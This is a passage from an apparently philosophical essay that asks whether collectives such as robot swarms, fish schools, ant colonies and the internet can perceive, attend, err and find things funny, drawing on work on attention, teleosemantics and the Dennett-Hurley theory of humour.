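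Under one rule, a robot copied the choice of a random neighbour. This worked well, but the swarm often deadlocked when some of the robots' information came from sources such as stubborn robots that never changed their choice or messages that an attacker had altered. Under the other rule, which resembles the honeybees' stop signals, a robot that heard the opposite choice from a neighbour first became undecided, and only undecided robots adopted a neighbour's colour. Swarms using this rule decided faster and coped better with a wide range of biases. However, a swarm that has agreed on red no longer represents how much red there is.

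### Twenty robots and a field of flowers

Schwitzgebel and Nelson give an example with numbers. The twenty robots of platoon A look at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen represent it as 50% blue and four as 70% blue. What Aleph, the orbiting computer, represents depends on its rule:

| Rule | What Aleph represents |
|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 50% blue |
| Weighted average | (16 × 50% + 4 × 70%) / 20 = 54% blue |
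| Spread of credences | 80% confidence in "50% blue", 20% confidence in "70% blue" |

The spread of credences also averages 54%, but it preserves the disagreement. If Aleph must send enough bags for the blue flowers in a field of 1,000, it would send 500 under the first rule and 540 under the second. Under the third, it could send 500 and keep another 200 ready. A different spread, with 70% confidence in "50% blue", 20% in "60% blue" and 10% in "70% blue", also averages 54%, so Aleph can't tell from the average alone what the robots reported.

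Robots with better cameras or a better view may also deserve more weight. If the four each counted three times as much as any other robot, the average would rise to about 59%.

Aleph then sends its answer back. If the answer is 50%, it confirms what sixteen robots already believed, contradicts what four believed, and is new to the nine platoons that have never seen the field. The four might accept it, compromise on 60%, or divide their confidence equally between 50% and 70%.

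If Aleph sends back the average instead, and each robot in platoon A moves its estimate halfway towards it, the sixteen go to 52% and the four to 62%. The average is still 54%, but the gap between the two groups has halved. After several more rounds, nearly all of them would represent the field as about 54% blue, a figure that none of them reported at first.

### Perceiving without a single percept

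If the robots kept their different figures and Aleph never combined them, it would be unclear whether the system perceived the field at all.

One answer is that it would not, and that there would just be twenty robots perceiving it. Schwitzgebel remarks that we might not want to call a fully distributed system a group mind. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that when people solve a problem by pooling their knowledge and skills, they show group-level cognition only in a "Pickwickian sense", one so unusual that it hardly counts. That argument concerns agents who intend to work together, which shiners presumably don't. But Huebner's principle leads to a similar conclusion about fish. If rules for individual fish are enough to produce what the school does, we don't need to posit a percept at the level of the school.

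The other answer is that a merged percept is only one way to guide behaviour, and that requiring one assumes the architecture people seem to have. In Heins's simulations, larger schools were better at staying in dark areas. Yet in schools of 256 fish, the single overall estimate matched the gradient at the school's centre poorly, with a cosine of 0.54. Estimates for separate patches of the school were more accurate. Evidently, different parts of a large school can follow different local gradients while the school as a whole still stays in dark areas.

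Defenders of this answer can also point out that rules for individual neurons may be enough to produce what a brain does, yet nobody concludes from this that brains don't perceive. Huebner could reply that nobody can yet explain human vision without mentioning representations, whereas the fish-by-fish model already explains the school's behavior. Heins has not yet shown that the school-level account predicts anything the fish-by-fish model misses. The school therefore meets the functional definition of perception, but the case that it *represents* the gradient is much weaker.

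The definition requires the parts' information to be combined somewhere, but this can happen in an action as well as in a percept. A school of fish that stays together can move in only one direction at a time, and that direction depends on differences in speed between fish, which no single fish has. Robots that each pick their own flowers and never act on one another's reports don't combine their information. If the same twenty robots were harnessed to one cart, and each pulled towards the part of the field it took to be bluest, the cart's path would depend on all their views together, even if neither Aleph nor any robot had worked out an average.

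## Attention

*No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) argues that psychologists use the word "attention" for too many different abilities, such as picking out one event, ignoring a distraction, doing several tasks at once and staying ready for something that may not happen. One mechanism seems unlikely to produce all of these. Psychologists also use the word both for what they want to explain and for the explanation, so saying that a driver saw a cyclist because she was paying attention may only repeat that she saw him.

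Hommel and colleagues would stop using "attention" as a name for any particular system in the brain. The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz banned the word in her laboratory for a year, according to *Attention*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium programme. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) replies that the word has worked well as a loose concept. The philosopher Wayne Wu thinks the confusion comes from treating attention as a mechanism. In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (2025), he argues that attention explains nothing and itself needs explaining.

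Human attention would be a poor standard for a colony because its definition is still disputed. But some of the competing definitions barely depend on human anatomy, so we can try applying them to other systems.

### Selection, unison and surprise

Suppose an ant colony is moving to a new nest when some of its workers find a spill of sugar. What is the colony attending to?

Wu (2024), in *Attention*, defines attending to a target as mentally selecting it to guide a response. Selection alone is not enough, since light receptors in the eye select certain wavelengths without attending to them. Wu gives the example of a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. It sees both, but it will starve unless something, such as a whim or a ray of sun on one bale, determines which one it walks to.

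The word "mentally" would exclude the colony until someone showed that it had a mind. A functional definition could require only that one of several available targets guides what the whole system does. A honeybee swarm meets this requirement when stop signals have suppressed the dances for rival sites and the swarm flies to the chosen site. The ant colony attends to the sugar if it interrupts its move and collects the sugar instead.

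This version makes attention hard to distinguish from decision. That may not be a fault, since Hommel and colleagues report that neuroscientists have tried for decades, without success, to separate attention from intention in one region of the human brain. A more direct objection is Buehler's argument in *Seeing Circles* that cognitive science allows for people selecting something for a task without attending to it. If so, a swarm's selection of a site would not show that the swarm attends to anything.

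The philosopher Christopher Mole holds that attention is a manner of doing things, like haste, rather than a process. In *What is Attention?*, Mole and Henry compare it to unison in an orchestra, which isn't located in any one player and is possible with any melody. On Mole's theory of "cognitive unison", an agent performs a task attentively if none of the cognitive resources it could use for the task are busy with something that doesn't serve the task.

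If we count ants as cognitive resources, the colony moves to a new nest attentively as long as no ant that could help is collecting sugar instead. This definition suits distributed systems because it requires no centre, but it has odd results. A colony with ten ants carrying larvae and a thousand resting would count as attentive, because the idle ants are not busy with anything else. A colony that feeds its young and guards its entrance while it forages would seldom be fully attentive to anything. Mole accepts a similar conclusion about people.

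Mole also requires the agent to understand the task in a way that guides its performance and lets it deal with alternatives. A colony that finds a new route when something blocks the old one deals with alternatives, though "understanding" is a strong word for that. Watzl, in *Attention is Cognitive Unison*, a review of Mole's book of that name, objects that someone whose mind drifts to a noise at the window is attending to the noise without doing anything attentively. Mole would probably call a colony that loses a third of its workers to the sugar distracted, while on Watzl's view its attention could have drifted to the sugar.

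Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi offer a measure. They assume an observer with several models of the world, each with a probability that changes as data arrive. Bayesian surprise is the size of the change:

*S*(*D*) = Σ *P*(*M*|*D*) log₂ [*P*(*M*|*D*) / *P*(*M*)]

*P*(*M*) is the probability of model *M* before the system receives the data *D*, *P*(*M*|*D*) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the models. *Novelty or Surprise?* gives the unit of surprise as the "wow", which for a single model corresponds to a doubling of its probability. Attention can then be defined as allocating limited processing capacity to whatever produces the most surprise.

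For an example, take the squad of humanoids that surrounds an airplane in *Possible Architectures of Group Minds*, and suppose that the orbiting ship puts the probability of an engine fire at 10%. Each humanoid reports smoke 90% of the time if there is a fire and 10% of the time if there isn't. When humanoid B3 reports smoke, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a fire to 50%, and the surprise is:

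0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) = 1.16 − 0.42 = 0.74 wows

A report of no smoke would have lowered the probability of a fire to about 1%, a surprise of only 0.10 wows.

An event can be improbable without being surprising. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's example of a television that suddenly shows static. The static is very surprising at first. Once the viewer expects it, each new pattern of dots is still extremely improbable but no longer surprising, because it changes none of the viewer's beliefs.

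The measure has some support in people. *Active Fovea-Based Vision Through Computationally-Effective Model-Based Prediction* reports that maps of surprise across an image are among the best predictors of where people look. The formula can be applied to systems without eyes, but it requires models and probabilities. Engineers can program these into a network. For an ant colony, someone would have to show that a physical quantity in the colony functions as a probability, as Heins has tried to do for schools of fish. The result also depends on which models the investigator includes, since the sugar is surprising only if the colony has expectations about food.

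### Turning another unit's eyes

In Schwitzgebel's group mind, the ship may turn B2's eyes to the left because of something B3 sensed. He compares this to a person who hears a surprising sound and looks towards it. The engine fire shows how such a mechanism could work.

When B3 reports smoke, the ship raises its estimate of the probability of a fire to 50%. It then works out which further observation would probably change that estimate most. Before B3's report, another look at the engine would have yielded 0.21 wows on average, because it would most likely have shown no smoke, which would have changed the estimate little. Now it would yield 0.53, if B2's errors are independent of B3's. The ship therefore has B2 turn its eyes to the engine, and B2 loses sight of whatever it was watching. If B2 also sees smoke, the estimate rises to 90%, and if not, it falls back to 10%.

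This counts as attention under the surprise definition. It also counts under the functional version of Wu's definition if the engine goes on to guide what the system does. Under Mole's definition, it depends on whether other humanoids that could help are busy elsewhere.

The attention could belong to the individual humanoids, the ship, or the whole system. If B3 announced "smoke on the left" and B2 chose to look, each unit's own attention would explain the turning, as when one person in a crowd points at the sky and the rest look up. B2's own attention would not explain it if the signal moved B2's eyes directly and nothing in B2's own view gave it a reason to look there. But a critic could then say that the ship is attending and the humanoids are only its cameras. The case for attention by the whole would be stronger if there were no ship and the humanoids signaled to one another until most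 of their eyes had settled on one target, without any single unit making the selection.

### Alarmed fish

Golden shiners, which find shade as a shoal, also startle one another. When one fish darts away, often for no visible reason, its neighbours may follow. In *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups*, Sosna, Twomey and colleagues (2019) asked why these alarms spread further when the fish have reason to expect danger. They filmed schools of 40 fish before and after adding Schreckstoff, a substance that injured fish skin releases.

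On first exposure, the typical distance between nearest neighbours fell by about 2 cm. Each fish saw four or five fewer neighbours, but those it did see filled about 16 percentage points more of its view. Alarms became more frequent, and each one spread to about one more fish on average.

Sosna and colleagues found no evidence that the alarms spread further because each fish had become more sensitive to its neighbours' movements. A fish's chance of responding depended mainly on how far away the startled fish was and how large it looked compared with other visible neighbours. Knowing whether the startle came before or after the Schreckstoff did not significantly improve the prediction. In a model of how alarms spread, the change in spacing was enough to account for the larger alarms. By the third exposure, the fish still startled more often but no longer bunched together, and their alarms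 spread no further than before.

Individual fish started more alarms and swam closer together, but their rule for responding to a neighbour apparently stayed the same. That may not be true of every species. *Collective order and group structure of shoaling fish* describes an earlier experiment in which alarm cues seemed to alter the interaction rules of X-ray tetras.

In *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021) used the same data to simulate other spacings between fish. They measured sensitivity as the extra share of the school that responds when two fish startle at once instead of one. It was 3.5 percentage points in calm schools and 5.8 in alarmed ones, and would have peaked at about 20 if the fish were packed almost as tightly as their bodies allow. They suggest that schools stay below the peak because a more sensitive school would also react to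 more false alarms.

The school therefore stores information about risk in its spacing, which changes how the whole school responds. This is closer to vigilance than to selective attention, because the experiment does not show the school favouring one target over another. To test for selection, experimenters could present a threat on one side and see whether the school became more responsive to alarms there and less responsive to alarms elsewhere.

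### Popular topics online

In social media research, "collective attention" means how much a population reads or writes about a topic. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) examined the 50 most used Twitter hashtags in every hour from 2013 to 2016. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags made the top 50, for an average of 17.5 hours each over the year. In 2016, 36,703 did, for an average of 11.9 hours. Topics peaked at about the same height but rose and fell faster. Books, films, Google searches and Reddit discussions showed a similar acceleration, while Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations showed almost none.

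Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain this with a model in which topics compete for a limited supply of attention. In its simplified form, the volume *L*ᵢ of posts on topic *i* changes as follows:

d*L*ᵢ/d*t* = *rL*ᵢ(1 − *rY*ᵢ − *c* Σⱼ *L*ⱼ)

People imitate one another, so a topic grows in proportion to its present volume. *Y*ᵢ measures how many past posts on the topic the public still remembers, and it slows growth because people get bored. The last term represents competition from all other topics *j*, with strength *c*. The rate *r* is how fast people produce and consume posts. Raising *r* alone made topics rise and fall faster without making their peaks higher, which matches the data.

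None of this shows that anyone's attention span has shrunk. Suppose a thousand people each spend an hour on a topic. If they do so at different times over a week, the group's attention to the topic lasts a week. If they all do so on Monday, it lasts no more than a day, although each person still spends an hour on the topic.

A topic's lifetime is therefore a feature of the population and not of any member. It also depends on how people affect one another. *Unraveling the Origin of Social Bursts in Collective Attention* notes that successful models of online activity are self-exciting, meaning that each event makes further events more likely. But such influence is not enough for the population as a whole to have attention. Twitter's users had no common task, and no shared model of the world that a hashtag could change. The leading hashtag also did not usually guide anything they did as a group.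 Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues distinguish their use of the term from the psychological one. Their measurement is best described as a sum of the attention of individuals who influence one another. A nation whose parliament dropped its other business to debate the week's leading topic would be a better candidate.

### Attention in transformers

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, "attention" refers to a weighting operation. For each piece of text, the network calculates how relevant the other available pieces are, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the information in the pieces. Three pieces might get weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network runs many of these operations in parallel, with different weights.

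The attention operation comes closest to Wu's definition, because it lets some inputs influence the output more than others. But it is only a mechanism, and no single weighting determines what the network does. A whole model that answers a question by drawing on one paragraph of a long document meets the functional version of Wu's definition, whatever mechanism it uses. The operation does not meet Mole's definition, because it runs whether or not the rest of the network's processing serves the task. It does not meet the surprise definition either, because its weights come from learned measures of relevance, not from how much an input changes the probabilities of a set of models. In its standard form, it does not ration processing, because it compares every piece of text with every other piece available to it.

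### Systems with nothing to ration

The surprise definition, as stated here, assumes that a system cannot process everything it receives. Much of twentieth-century psychology made the same assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on attention traces to Donald Broadbent. In 1958 he compared the brain to a telephone exchange with limited capacity. A Matrioshka Brain might be able to analyse everything its sensors detect at once. If so, it would not need to favour the surprising parts.

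A large distributed system might still need to select what to act on. According to the same entry, theories like Wu's treat attention as a way of managing too much capacity, not too little. For example, a donkey that sees two bales of hay has to select one because it can't walk to both at once.

Some actions don't require an animal to select one target. Hommel and colleagues point out that an animal fleeing two predators can average the two escape directions and get away from both. But if it averages the directions of two pieces of food, it passes between them and misses both. They suggest that selective attention in vertebrates evolved from circuits for approach, in which one action has to suppress the other.

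A distributed system can sometimes avoid choosing between options by pursuing several at once. An ant colony between two piles of sugar can send workers to each. But a honeybee swarm with one queen must settle on one home, so it needs some way to select a site. If an investigator finds no sign of selection in a large system, the system may be unable to select, or it may just have had enough parts to deal with everything at the same time.

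## Error

An investigator can study thresholds, perception and attention by changing something in a system's surroundings and recording what the system does. Finding errors also requires a norm, a standard by which a state or response counts as correct or incorrect. If an ant colony moves into a bright nest when a better, dark one is available, a camera records ants walking, and their walking has physical causes whichever nest they choose. The move is a mistake only under a norm.

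We can often find the norm for a person's choice by asking what they were trying to do. We can't ask a colony, so anyone who calls its choice wrong has to say where the norm comes from. The norm need not be a demand on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers who base such norms on biological functions usually regard them as descriptive. For example, a heart that can't pump blood is defective, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything about it.

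### Four kinds of failure

"Error" can refer to at least four things, all of which could happen to a colony looking for a nest:

- **A broken part.** A scout with damaged antennae can't judge the sites it visits.
- **A poor outcome.** The colony picks the best nest available, and the next day a hiker steps on it.
- **Misrepresentation.** Ants crowd into a poor nest, and the crowd acts as a signal that the nest is good.
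- **A registered error.** The colony responds to the fact that its earlier signal was wrong, for example by relying less on crowds.

A system can misrepresent something without malfunctioning, coming to harm or registering the mistake. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat misrepresents the paper, but may have excellent eyesight. A colony that flees because of a false alarm might happen to escape a flood. A system could also fail to register most of its mistakes.

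### The disjunction problem

Misrepresentation is the hardest of these to define. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never misrepresent anything. An example from the philosopher Fred Dretske shows why.

Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We can call this a mistake if the state of the bacteria's magnets means "less oxygen this way". But if the state represents whatever triggers it, it means "less oxygen or a bar magnet this way", which is true in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If A and B both trigger a state, we need a reason to say that B is a mistake and not part of what the state means.

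### Norms from selection

One answer is that a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour earlier instances of that trait. On this view, an emu that can't fly isn't defective, because recent selection has not maintained its wings for flight.

In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Since things can fail to perform their functions, this seems to allow for error. Some bacteria have internal magnets that were useful because they led the bacteria to oxygen-poor mud, so the magnets fail when a nearby bar magnet leads the bacteria elsewhere. But Dretske noticed that the magnets led to the mud by following the local magnetic field, so selection favoured that too. If their function is to indicate the local field, they make no error beside a bar magnet.

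Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues that its state could represent instead of that thing. A firm might meet this condition, since it can learn to detect falling demand from sales, surveys or the behaviour of its suppliers, but an ant colony with a fixed set of cues would not. But the requirement also seems to rule out mistakes by innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for representation.

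Ruth Millikan instead defines a representation's content through its consumer, which is whatever uses the representation. The content is the condition that has historically allowed the consumer to do its job. The systems that move the bacterium needed low-oxygen mud, and magnetism was useful only because it led them there, so the bar magnet causes a mistake.

Millikan's theory applies naturally to a colony choosing a nest. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* explains that workers detect whether a site has enough support by how often they meet other ants there. When it does, they start carrying their nestmates to it. The crowd is the signal, and the carriers are its consumers. Carrying helped past colonies when the crowded site was a good one, so a crowd in a poor nest would misrepresent that nest as good. Many ants together produce this signal, although each carrier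 responds to its own encounters.

Natural selection doesn't always give a signal a single meaning. In Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe*, clonal raider ants consistently attacked ants of other genotypes. But young ants that lived in a foreign colony for a month came to smell like its members and were not aggressive towards them. Such an ant could be mistaking the colony's members for relatives, or correctly recognising that they share its scent. Outside the laboratory, relatives and colony-mates are probably the same ants most of the time, so selection for recognising one would also have favoured recognising the other.

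Using a system's history as the norm for error has another drawback. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that such theories are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its past. Suppose two computer networks were physically identical, but one had come together by chance. Under these theories, only the other could make mistakes, although both would do the same things.

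### Norms from self-maintenance

The philosopher Mark Bickhard bases the norm on what a system is doing now. A candle flame helps keep itself going, because its heat melts wax and draws in fresh air. A bacterium also changes what it does to suit its circumstances. It swims on while sugar is increasing and tumbles in a new direction when it isn't. For Bickhard, a process has a function if it helps such a system persist, and a state represents the world by presupposing that some activity will work there. A bacterium that swims up a gradient of saccharin, which doesn't feed it, presupposes something false.

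This norm would apply to an ant colony even if an experimenter had assembled it last week. It would also apply to a firm that keeps itself in business, whether or not its methods arose through selection.

Persistence can be the wrong standard for error. A company set up to build one bridge hasn't failed if it closes when the bridge opens. The standard also depends on where we draw the system's boundary, since an action that preserves a firm may ruin one of its divisions.

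### Norms from a purpose

Designers and users can also supply norms. Suppose engineers build a network of ground sensors to detect earthquakes, and a passing lorry sets off a false alarm. If the city's traffic department starts using the same network to count lorries, the state a lorry causes is now correct and an earthquake would cause the false alarm, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

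Researchers supply norms in this way when they study colonies. Reina and colleagues tested simulated honeybee swarms for psychophysical laws, and defined the "error rate" as how often a swarm chose the site that the modellers had given the lower value. This norm is clear, but it belongs to the modellers. Purposes also can't explain how representation first arises, because having a purpose already involves representing something. Whether *every* mental description depends on an observer is a wider question.

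### Easy choices and hard ones

In one experiment, ant colonies made more mistakes than single ants when the choice was easy. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy et al., 2013) describes how whole colonies and isolated workers of the rock ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* chose between two nests. One nest was always dark, and the experimenters varied the brightness of the other. These ants prefer the dark, perhaps because a nest with fewer holes is easier to defend and to keep at a steady temperature.

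When one nest was only slightly darker than the other, colonies were more likely than single ants to choose it. As the difference grew, both improved, but the single ants improved more and overtook the colonies. Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds* that on the easiest choices, the single ants were right 90% of the time and the colonies 80%.

Pooling opinions would not by itself produce this reversal. Suppose 25 ants judged independently and the majority decided. On a hard choice, where each ant is right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. On an easy choice, where each is right 90% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. The colony would do better than a single ant on both.

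Real ants influence one another. A worker that likes a site leads a nestmate there, and if that ant agrees, it leads another. Better sites gain support faster, and once a site has enough, workers begin carrying the rest of the colony to it. In the mathematical model by Sasaki and colleagues, this positive feedback amplifies small differences between similar nests. It can also lock the colony into the worse, brighter nest if many ants happen to find it early. Those ants may know nothing about the dark nest, whereas a single ant is likely to visit both and easily see which is better. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* reports simulations of groups whose members could only accept or reject each option, and the results fit the same pattern.

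A colony that picks the bright nest is in error by the experimenters' norm, and by Millikan's theory the crowd there probably misrepresents the site. But this need not mean that anything in the colony is defective. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) argues that positive feedback is a shortcut that often gives fast and accurate decisions. It shows that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so a group whose feedback suits one number can look irrational when an experimenter offers it another. Selection might have favoured a method that is wrong in a fifth of easy cases if it saved enough time or did well enough in the hard ones.

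Selection is also an awkward norm for single ants. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that workers rarely decide in isolation and did not evolve to maximise their fitness alone. Their ability to compare nests may help when a colony has split between two sites. So the 90% score is a success by the experimenters' norm, but on a task that an ant rarely faces.

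### Consistency as a norm

Researchers can test whether a colony's choices are consistent without deciding which nest is better. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test in which 26 ant colonies chose between nest A, which was dark but had a large entrance, and nest B, which was bright but had a small one. The colonies split about equally between them. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a nest like B but brighter. People and other animals often come to prefer an option when a worse version of it appears beside it, but the decoys did not affect the colonies' choices. Chan and colleagues note that individual ants are susceptible to decoys.

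By this norm, colonies make fewer errors than their members. But inconsistency need not be an error. A person can reasonably pay more for an umbrella when it is raining. *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics* (2023) describes research in which colonies assessed nests by how much they stood to gain by moving. The same nest could be worth more to a colony in one situation than in another, so nests that colonies assessed under different conditions did not belong in a single ranking.

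The same review describes a clearer candidate for a mistake. Some colonies encountered an alternative nest before they had to move. When they later moved, they avoided that nest in favour of an unfamiliar one, even when the unfamiliar one was worse. This is a poor outcome if the experimenters ranked the nests correctly. It could still come from a useful policy, such as avoiding sites the colony passed over when it had time to look for something better.

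### Ants in a circle

Army ants can fail as a group while each ant does what it normally does. When something disrupts the chemical trail and cuts a group of foragers off from the main column, they may run in a densely packed circle, called a mill, until they die of exhaustion, according to an account quoted in the New Statesman. Researchers have reproduced mills in the laboratory and explained them with simple rules for how each ant responds to the others.

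*Now popularly referred to as a "death spiral"* (2010), a post on the blog TYWKIWDBI, quotes a description of an ant mill that the naturalist William Beebe saw in Guyana. It was 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) around, and each ant took two and a half hours to complete a circuit. The mill lasted two days, and bodies piled up along the route. Then a few workers strayed from the trail and broke the circle, and the rest marched off into the forest.

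Every ant in a mill can be working normally. By Millikan's theory, the mistake could be in the trail. Following trails helped earlier ants because the trails usually led to food, the nest or the rest of the raid, but the mill's trail leads only back to itself. The ants that follow the trail are its consumers, and the trail misrepresents where they will end up.

Under the self-maintenance norm, whether an ant mill is an error depends on which system is being judged. The circling ants keep laying the trail they follow, so the mill maintains itself until they die and counts as working by that norm. For the colony, which loses those ants, the mill is a serious error. Only the colony feeds and reproduces itself, which is a good reason to treat it as the system, although the ants in the mill are no longer in contact with it.

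Beebe's mill also shows that a mistake can end without the system registering it as an error. The stragglers saved the others, but there is no sign that they or the group detected anything wrong. If an ant's job was to follow the trail, only the stragglers failed at it.

### Bias or good judgement?

The higher heat threshold of larger raider ant colonies is a useful test of these norms. Gal and Kronauer point out that the effect of size would be a bias if the colony were estimating an objective danger point. Ground at 35 °C is equally dangerous whatever the size of the colony. But waiting could be good judgement if a larger colony loses more by moving.

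The cost explanation can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the ground is deadly, *L* what the colony would lose by staying on deadly ground, and *C* what it would lose by moving. The colony should leave when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the ground is deadly 20% of the time at 34 °C and 40% of the time at 36 °C. A small colony that leaves at 34 °C is choosing well if its loss from moving would be 20% of its loss from staying on deadly ground. A large colony that leaves at 36 °C is choosing equally well if its loss from moving would be 40% of its loss from staying on deadly ground.

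As long as danger rises with temperature, almost any threshold is the best one for some ratio of *C* to *L*, so the response curves can't show whether larger colonies are biased or careful. Experimenters could measure *C* and *L* separately, for example by comparing the share of brood that colonies of different sizes lose when they move and when they stay. If large colonies lost no greater share by moving than small ones, that would be evidence against the idea that losses from moving explain their different thresholds.

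Even these measurements would not determine which norm is correct. They would matter to someone who thinks the response is for protecting the colony, but someone who thinks it is for reporting a fixed danger point could accept them all and still call the large colonies biased.

### When a system registers its own mistake

Bickhard thinks that a theory of representation must explain how a system can detect its own errors. He argues that if an organism's norms come from natural selection, the organism has no access to them, because it can't compare its present state with the history that fixed its functions. Some theories hold that humour also depends on detecting a mistake.

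To register that one of its own states is wrong, a system needs another source of information to check that state against, and a mismatch has to change what the system does. Correcting a situation isn't enough. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room by turning on the heating, but if its thermometer reads five degrees too high, it can't detect the error.

Computer networks can detect some of their own errors by simple means. Suppose one machine sends another the seven bits 1011001. It adds an eighth bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. There are already four, so it adds a 0. If interference flips one bit on the way, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s and can ask for the message again. If interference flips two bits, the count is even, and the receiver accepts a corrupted message. The network has then made an error without registering it. The network carries out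 this check itself, using a norm that engineers set.

Ant colonies that split between two nests and later reunite are a less certain example. *Symmetry breaking and pivotal individuals* reports that when the two nests were identical, divided colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* reunited at the one that held the queen. When one nest was darker, they reliably reunited there, even if the queen was in the brighter one. The colony thus reverses part of an earlier choice, at some risk to the queen.

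This could be a registered error, since ants that settled in the worse nest end up in the better one. But the ants may just be applying their usual preference for dark nests again, with no state that marks the first choice as wrong. Experimenters could distinguish the two by splitting the same colonies repeatedly. If a colony that had to reunite took longer to commit the next time, for example by waiting for more ants to support a site, its mistake would have changed its decision process as well as its location.

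### Systems that nobody selected or designed

Engineers designed the internet's machines and protocols, but no one designed the whole network as it now exists. It also did not descend from earlier internets that competed with one another. If norms come only from selection or design, the internet's parts can make mistakes, but it is hard to see how the whole network could.

The internet can fail its users. In 1986, parts of it slowed almost to a halt. When a computer received no reply in time, it sent its data again, which increased the congestion and delayed other replies. As in the ant mill, the parts followed their rules and the result was a breakdown. Engineers then changed the rules. The slowdown was a failure for everyone who wanted to send a message, but it doesn't show that the network as a whole had misrepresented anything.

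A state can carry information about the world without being able to misrepresent it. Internet traffic in most countries falls at night, so someone who saw only the pattern of traffic around the world could work out roughly where it was dark. If a power cut stopped a country's traffic at noon, an observer who concluded that it was night there would be wrong, but the traffic would not misrepresent anything, because it has no function of indicating the time.

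According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't require copying, and that it is enough for some things to last while others disappear. Operators keep the routes and rules that work and drop those that don't, so if Garson is right, the surviving ones could acquire functions that no designer intended. Those routes and rules would then have norms, but this kind of selection would give norms to the internet as a whole only if something about its overall organisation had lasted because of what it did.

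Self-maintenance is a more promising norm for the whole. The internet can redirect messages around a broken cable, which helps keep it running. But people generate its electricity and repair its cables, for reasons of their own. If we include those people in the system, it maintains itself much better, but it is then closer to an economy than to a network of machines, and some of its norms are the purposes of the people in it.

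## Humour

A system could detect its own mistakes without enjoying it. People often do enjoy it, and *Inside Jokes* (Hurley, Dennett and Adams, 2011) argues that humour began as a reward for catching mistakes. The evidence for this theory and its rivals comes from people and jokes, so applying any of these theories to a colony or a network tests a definition but doesn't yet tell us anything about colonies or networks.

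### Catching a false belief

Greengross and Mankoff (2012), in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, a review of the book, quote its conditions for the basic kind of humour. In plainer words, they are:

1. An idea is active in a "mental space", the part of working memory that holds someone's current understanding of a situation.
2. The idea got in covertly, without the person examining it.
3. The person takes it to be true.
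4. It turns out to be false, in the sense that it loses to a competing idea.
5. The discovery causes no strong negative feeling.

The reward is mirth, the pleasure of finding something funny.

Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian* includes a joke that meets all five conditions: "I was wondering why the Frisbee was getting bigger, and then it hit me." The listener takes "it hit me" to mean "I realised why", without considering another meaning. But a Frisbee that seems to grow is flying towards the speaker, so the listener rejects the first meaning in favour of the literal one. Nobody is badly hurt, and the listener is amused.

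The second condition separates humour from ordinary surprise. David Guaspari's Washington Examiner review, *Hee Hee=MC2*, gives the example of someone who plans to use Fred's office because Fred is away, and then finds Fred at his desk. That mistake is obvious. Other mistakes go unnoticed unless the brain looks for them, and looking uses resources that a busy brain needs for other things. According to the theory, mirth evolved to make the search worthwhile. Dennett told Tufts Now that the brain does this checking only if it's fun.

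Greengross and Mankoff think the theory works very well for jokes with a punchline and less well elsewhere. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents. It costs five. People who learn this have just caught a false belief, but they don't usually laugh. Conversely, someone who says "nice weather" in the rain can be funny even though nobody believed the weather was nice. People also laugh at television episodes they have already seen.

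The theory can account for the last example because it allows for "third-person" humour, in which the mistaken belief is someone else's. Guaspari notes that this kind of joke should still be funny when repeated. A viewer can know exactly what is about to happen to Inspector Clouseau and still enjoy that Clouseau doesn't.

In *Does Evolution Have A Sense of Humor?*, Kaufman objects that the theory is too intellectual to explain slapstick or dirty and ethnic jokes. He also thinks it is hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a later cultural use of a device that evolved for something else. The theory can explain some slapstick as third-person humour, at least when the victim has misjudged the situation. According to the book, sex and stereotypes make a dirty or ethnic joke funnier when it already contains a false belief. Each reply is reasonable, but together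 they tend to support Kaufman's complaint that the theory is hard to refute. In a reply to other critics on HuffPost, Hurley and his co-authors deny that their case rests only on argument and intuition, and dismiss as unimaginative the charge that it can't be falsified. Hurley has also said that psychologists could test the details of the mechanism.

Kaufman prefers to explain humour as comic relief from the incongruities of human nature. That might be right about people, but it would exclude a colony by definition.

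### Guessing before a deadline

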